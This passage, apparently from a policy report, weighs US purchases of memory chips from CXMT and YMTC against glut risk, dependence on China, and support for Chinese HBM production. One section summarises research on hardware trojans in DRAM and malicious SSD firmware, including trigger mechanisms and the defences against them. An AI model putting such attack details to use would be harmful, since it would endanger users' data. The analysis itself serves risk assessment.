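| Reserving output for consumer companies | None | About 8% more for non-server devices if servers give up 5% | No new factory needed |
| Consumer tax credits | None at first | No added memory | Depends on Congress |

### The risk of a glut

All these new factories could eventually produce too much memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a September paper for CSIS (Howell, 2026), includes future overcapacity among the questions that the AI-driven shortage raises for the US. Castellano (2026) warns in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the real danger may come when the new plants start up. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a glut could come as early as 2028, and that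 this worry had halted a rally in memory makers' shares.

Orders made during a shortage can mislead chipmakers about how much to build. Counterpoint warns of double ordering, in which a nervous customer orders the same chips from two suppliers and cancels one order when the other arrives. Qualifying CXMT as a fallback makes this easier. If several PC makers double ordered, CXMT and SK Hynix could both plan for sales that only one of them would get.

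Wang and colleagues are less worried about a glut. They expect the shortage to last, potentially through 2028, even after counting all planned wafers. The forecasts differ mainly because nobody knows how much memory AI data centres will need in two years. A small fall in data centres' orders could have a large effect because servers already account for most of the market.

The timing of any glut affects whether a US company should buy from CXMT. A PC maker that begins qualifying CXMT's chips now may get its first large deliveries in 2028, which will be useful if the shortage continues. If a glut has begun by then, the PC maker will be able to buy better chips from its old suppliers at falling prices, and will have used months of engineering time on a fallback it no longer needs.

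## What harm the purchases could do

US companies could get only a few chips from CXMT, so even modest harm might outweigh the benefit. But small purchases would also create less dependence on China and give less support to its chip industry. Even one compromised chip, though, could do harm if it were in the right computer.

### Compromised devices

A tampered DRAM chip could corrupt data, crash the machine, or copy data to a part of memory where an attacker's software could read it. It could not send a laptop's contents to Beijing by itself, because an ordinary DRAM chip does not run programs or connect to a network. It stores data at addresses the processor sends and returns the data when the processor requests it.

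Nagarajan, De and colleagues (2020), in *TrappeD*, showed in simulations how a hardware trojan, a circuit hidden in a memory chip, could leak or destroy data. The trojan stays inactive until an attacker's program has accessed a chosen address 1,837 times, with each access adding a little charge to a tiny capacitor. In one version, it then links another row of memory cells to the attacker's row. Reading a DRAM row drains its cells, so the chip writes the data back afterwards, and the link copies that data into the attacker's row too. Another version raises the voltage on the wires that should keep the cells closed, which makes their charge leak away. At 0.3 volts, 4.8% of the simulated cells lost their data too soon, and at 0.4 volts, 43.6% did.

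Such a circuit would be hard to find. The trigger takes up about one two-millionth of a typical memory chip, and a routine factory test would not access one address often enough to set it off. Months of qualification testing can show that a chip works reliably, but can't rule out an added circuit.

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that caught 99.998% of the trojans emulated on test chips. That figure covers only trojans that an attacker could add without knowing the design in detail. The chip's designer also has to build the method into the chip, and CXMT designs its own chips, so the method doesn't help a buyer that distrusts CXMT.

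The attack in *TrappeD* is harder to carry out than the simulations suggest. In their full demonstration, Nagarajan and colleagues put the trigger in the processor's cache, its small built-in memory, and only the rest of the trojan in the DRAM. CXMT does not make the processors. A trigger inside the DRAM would be harder to set off, because the cache handles most repeated requests before they reach the DRAM. The attacker also has to run a program on the victim's machine, and someone who can do that often has easier ways to steal data.

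#### Error correction and encryption

Many servers store extra check bits with their data to catch errors. If a trojan corrupted the data without changing the check bits to match, the check would fail and the attacker could at most crash the machine. The check probably would not catch a trojan that copied a whole row, because the check bits would be copied too.

Encryption protects better against copying. Intel and AMD both offer processors that encrypt everything they send to DRAM, according to *YAVIN* (2026), so a trojan would copy only scrambled data. A chip could still alter the data or return an old version of it. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that some Intel server processors also attach a code to each 64-byte block that reveals any change to the block. A laptop or phone may have neither protection.

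*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's memory modules and their sockets to extract secrets from encrypted memory. Both attacks exploited a weakness in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text.

A dishonest memory maker would not need the physical access that an outsider needs to install that device, because its chips already handle all the encrypted traffic. It would still need a way to get its observations out of the computer, and a memory chip has far less room for recording and analysis than a separate device. Encryption therefore makes a spying DRAM chip much less useful, but not harmless.

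Computer designers differ on whether to trust the memory maker. *Terracotta* (2026), a proposal for a more flexible memory controller, treats the DRAM vendor as trusted, while *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) treats everything outside the processor as untrusted. A company that buys CXMT memory for an ordinary laptop is mostly trusting CXMT.

#### Storage drives

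An attacker could do much more with a solid-state drive, because it has its own controller, a small processor that runs firmware and handles every file the computer saves. Malicious firmware could keep hidden copies of files or change a program before the computer loads it, and restarting the computer would not remove it. Testing is also less reassuring, because a later firmware update could compromise a drive that was clean when the buyer tested it.

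*Forensic Issues and Techniques to Improve Security in SSD with Flex Capacity* (2021) describes how an attacker could hide malicious code in the space a drive reserves for its own use, where even an administrator would be unlikely to notice it. A dishonest flash maker could also add spare cells that hold copies of a user's data and respond only to secret commands, according to *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020). Both papers describe possible attacks, not ones found in a commercial product.

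The risk from YMTC depends on which parts of the drive it supplies. The controller often encrypts data before sending it to the flash chips, as *Flexible In-NAND Cryptographic Processing for Secure Flash Storage* (2025) explains. If a US company buys bare flash from YMTC and uses a trusted supplier's controller that encrypts data this way, the YMTC chips hold only encrypted data. This protection fails if YMTC also supplies the controller or its firmware, as it might for a drive sold under its own brand. The user would then be safer if the computer encrypted files before sending them to the drive.

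#### Has either maker tampered with its chips?

No public evidence shows that CXMT or YMTC has tampered with a chip. FDD and Sobolik, who press the tampering claim hardest, describe what could happen but give no example from either company. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that hardware trojans should be taken seriously, citing a 2018 Bloomberg report that Chinese manufacturers had tampered with server motherboards used by Apple and Amazon. Apple and Amazon denied the report.

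The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, since a good trojan is hard to find. But standard memory chips would be a poor way to spy on a particular American. The maker usually can't tell which laptop a chip will end up in, and putting trojans in millions of chips would raise the chance of a discovery that could ruin its export business. Government purchases are more worrying because the buyer is known and worth targeting. Section 5949 will stop most of those purchases at the end of 2027.

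Confining the chips to products sold in China would greatly reduce this risk for Americans, though some would still encounter the chips through travel, resale or work in China. The broader limit that HP, Asus and Acer have adopted would also protect most Americans, but not people in allied countries.

### Dependence on China

China has repeatedly restricted exports of materials that its rivals need. The best-known case involves rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in, among other things, strong magnets for cars and missiles. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China retaliated with an unannounced two-month embargo on rare earths, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. Seaman (2019) is more cautious, noting that China vehemently denied imposing an embargo and that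 it gained little.

Japan got nearly 90% of its rare earth imports from China at the time, and prices rose tenfold within a year, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Japan solved its rare earth minerals dependency issue* (2023). Seaman reports that prices for some of the metals rose by 500% or more.

The high prices encouraged other suppliers. Molycorp in the US and Lynas in Australia and Malaysia were already investing, and their new mines and plants began to supply the world market. Buyers also found substitutes, and prices fell sharply, according to Conversable Economist's *The Rare Earths Shortage* (2015), which summarises research by Eugene Gholz. Even so, Japan needed years of government support to become less dependent on China, especially for processing.

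In 2025 China built a more lasting system of export controls. Since April of that year exporters have needed a licence for seven rare earths. *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risks of demand destruction* put the expected wait for a licence at 45 business days or more. In October China added five metals to the list and extended the rules to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. After talks with the US, it suspended the October rules for a year.

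On 9 November 2026 China extended that suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China still requires the licences it introduced in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It has also extended a suspension of curbs on other critical minerals bound for the US until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Short extensions like these maintain the threat of new restrictions during negotiations and make it hard for foreign companies to plan.

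#### Could China do the same with memory?

These cases show that China is willing to cut off supplies, but it has much less power over memory than over rare earths. China accounts for about 70% of rare earth mining, 85% of the first stage of processing and 90% of the production of metals, alloys and magnets, according to the United States Studies Centre. CXMT has 9% of DRAM revenue.

An export ban on CXMT's chips would also leave the world with as much memory as before. CXMT's chips would stay in China and replace some that Chinese companies now buy from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and those three could then sell the replaced chips to buyers outside China. Contracts would take time to adjust, and companies that had relied on CXMT would suffer meanwhile, but the ban would not cause a lasting worldwide shortage, as a rare earth ban could.

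The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is a closer precedent. After the Dutch government took control of the company in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of cheap, ordinary chips. In *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot*, MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites the episode as a warning to European companies. It advises them to build up stocks and keep Western memory chips certified and in regular use, even if they also buy Chinese ones.

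A US laptop maker could follow the same advice. If it still uses Samsung's version of a standard part, it can switch back without months of new tests. It might have to pay the spot price, which for a DDR5 chip in late November was about 16% above the October contract price. Replacing a tenth of its memory at that premium would raise its memory bill by 1.6%. If half its memory came from CXMT, the increase would be 8%, and the company might not find enough chips at any price.

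Most companies seem likely to stay near the safer end of that range. Kong Tuan Yuen of the National University of Singapore expects global companies to use CXMT mainly as a secondary source, according to Fortune's August article on CXMT's share offering.

US buyers could lose their Chinese supply even without a diplomatic dispute. Chinese government policy gives Chinese consumers some protection from the shortage, according to TechRadar's *SSD expert shares some worrying truths about Chinese chip makers*. If memory became scarcer, CXMT might serve its Chinese customers first and leave foreign ones short when they most needed a fallback.

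#### Subsidised competition

Dependence would be much more dangerous if the established makers shrank, and the display industry is a worrying example. The city of Hefei invested heavily in BOE, now the world's leading maker of display panels, and built a network of suppliers around it. As Chinese companies expanded in LCD panels, South Korean makers moved towards OLED, a more advanced and profitable type. Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022.

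MERICS warns that Western companies in many industries have left cheap, high-volume products to Chinese competitors, which then used their experience to move into more advanced ones. The established memory makers' move towards HBM looks similar. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, makes a related argument about foundational chips in a statement published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. He thinks state funding and pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic chips make Chinese makers very likely to gain market share, at least in products that differ little between suppliers.

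Like BOE, CXMT has had patient state investors, and their patience let it survive years that could have ruined a private company. According to Wang and colleagues, Hefei's investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan for the project and have never reduced their holdings. State investors still own more than 30% of the company.

| Period | CXMT's revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
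| 2023 | $1.2 billion | −113% |
| 2024 | $3.3 billion | −4.7% |
| 2025 | $8.6 billion | 37.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.8 billion | 89.5% |

In 2023 CXMT spent $2.13 on production for every dollar of revenue. Some of that was the cost of starting up new plants during a slump, so the figure does not prove that CXMT was deliberately underselling its rivals, but it does show that the state was willing to cover heavy losses. By the end of 2025, even after its first profitable year, CXMT had an accumulated deficit of 36.65 billion yuan.

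Still, DRAM differs from displays in ways that should protect the established makers. ChinaTalk's Aqib argues that makers of solar panels and electric cars compete on cost, while memory makers compete to reach the next manufacturing process, where export controls hold CXMT back. A memory maker that gave up conventional DRAM would also hurt its HBM business, whereas Samsung could leave LCD panels without harming its OLED business.

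These differences protect the most advanced products better than the rest. A buyer that needs cheap memory for a router may not care which process the maker used. In a slump, CXMT could win many such customers by selling at a loss, and the established makers might give up this part of the market.

US purchases would add only a little to this danger. CXMT is already building the plants that would produce the surplus. Its cash flow from operations was 254.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026). That is about seven times the deficit it had accumulated by the end of 2025, so CXMT could probably survive a moderate slump without more state help.

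Refusing CXMT's chips also leaves American buyers dependent on three companies. Akhter acknowledges that the established makers fixed prices in the 2000s and added too little capacity before the AI boom. Depending on them is a less serious problem than depending on a geopolitical rival, but a fourth supplier would have some value even after the shortage.

A China-only limit would reduce the direct risk of a cut-off. Take the phone maker that has enough memory from its usual suppliers for 85 million phones and uses CXMT's chips to reach 100 million. If China cut off the supply, the company could make only 85 million, but it could keep its American production going and make fewer phones for China. The cut-off would mostly hurt China's own consumers and factories. The limit would do nothing about subsidised competition, because CXMT could still use the sales to build its business.

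### A stronger Chinese chip industry

The worry about CXMT's growth is mostly about AI. Chinese companies can design AI processors but can't get enough HBM for them. The US has restricted exports of advanced HBM to China since December 2024, and buyers there pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies have raised the prices of their AI processors by 20–50%, partly because of memory costs.

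Chinese companies could therefore use extra HBM to make more AI processors fairly quickly. Huawei already shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, not far behind Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

CXMT has begun to fill the gap. In August The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. By late October it had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to start limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its chips were usable, Reuters' sources said, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests the memory performed more like the older HBM3.

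Digital Today reported a CXMT plan to use 60,000 wafers a month for HBM, while Wang and colleagues expect 30,000 by the end of 2026. Their estimate fits better with the slow start that Reuters described. Wang and colleagues think CXMT's share of the wafers used for HBM worldwide could rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028.

#### What carries over from conventional DRAM

HBM is made by stacking DRAM chips, so much of what CXMT learns from making phone and laptop memory is useful for HBM. As CXMT fixes defects in its manufacturing process, more of its HBM chips should work too. If the share of HBM3 chips that work rose from the 35% that Wang and colleagues estimate to 50%, the overall yield would rise from about 25% to 35%, and CXMT would get over 40% more HBM from the same number of wafers.

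Other HBM skills have little to do with conventional memory. Thin chips can crack, warp or overheat when CXMT stacks them, and these problems get worse with 12 layers instead of eight. Huawei also plans to use custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, according to Wang and colleagues, so experience with standard parts may help less there.

A US order would give CXMT almost no additional production experience, because its factories are already busy. CXMT learns about as much from making a wafer of chips for Xiaomi phones as from making one for iPhones.

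Technical help from American engineers could give CXMT something new, and the company's history shows how valuable individual experts can be. CXMT licensed patents from the collapsed German memory maker Qimonda and says it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents, but Wang and colleagues think the engineers it recruited mattered more in the long run. One of them, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and knew which of their designs would work in mass production. South Korean prosecutors have also charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

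Apple's engineers know a great deal about testing memory, but they do not run DRAM factories. They could tell CXMT which chips fail under heat or use too much power, and perhaps help find the cause, but they could not replace someone who had spent decades developing DRAM production. Their help would probably speed up CXMT's work on phone memory and have a smaller effect on HBM.

CXMT is making progress without them. In October it said it had verified engineering samples of DRAM made on its sixth-generation process, 杨 reported.

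#### How much US money would matter

CXMT does not need revenue from US customers to pay for HBM research. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 11.1 billion yuan, or 4% of its revenue, on research and development. Its cash flow from operations was 23 times its R&D spending.

Such orders would add little to CXMT's profit. For example, if US companies had bought 5% of its output in the third quarter and paid 10% more than the Chinese customers they replaced, the sales would have been worth about 6.5 billion yuan. But CXMT would have earned 5.9 billion of that anyway. The extra 0.6 billion would have increased its gross profit by just over half a percent.

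Investors are another source of money for CXMT. Its shares rose more than 500% on their first day of trading in July, and by the end of that week it was worth 3.54 trillion yuan ($523 billion), more than any other company in China. It can sell more shares if it needs to. In its prospectus, CXMT assigned 20.5 billion yuan to upgrading its production lines and technology and 9 billion to DRAM research. Akhter cites the prospectus as evidence of CXMT's plans for HBM, but Wang and colleagues say it does not mention HBM. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since upgrades to CXMT's DRAM process would help with both DRAM and HBM.

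Wang and colleagues also describe CXMT's domestic sales as effectively guaranteed, an advantage the South Korean makers did not have in their own market.

The Chinese government probably has more influence than any customer over how much HBM CXMT makes. A company interested only in profit would make very little HBM while conventional DRAM earns so much more, but CXMT is expanding its HBM production.

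#### When US orders would matter more

All this depends on the shortage. In 2023, when CXMT's revenue was $1.2 billion, a large contract from Apple could have transformed its finances. If prices collapse in 2028, CXMT will again need orders for its factories, and foreign customers that have already qualified its chips will be much more valuable. They would help it keep its production lines running and keep learning while competitors cut back.

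Kong expects foreign demand to combine with state investment and domestic purchasing in a "self-reinforcing cycle" that helps Chinese chipmakers move into more advanced products. The state and Chinese customers currently contribute most to this cycle, but foreign demand could matter more in a slump, which is the best reason to worry about purchases that look insignificant now.

Confining the chips to products sold in China would not reduce this problem, because CXMT gains as much from an iPhone sold in Shanghai as from one sold in Chicago. Limits on the purchases themselves would be more effective. The government could let companies buy only standard parts, with no engineering help beyond ordinary fault reports, and require the contracts to end when the shortage does.
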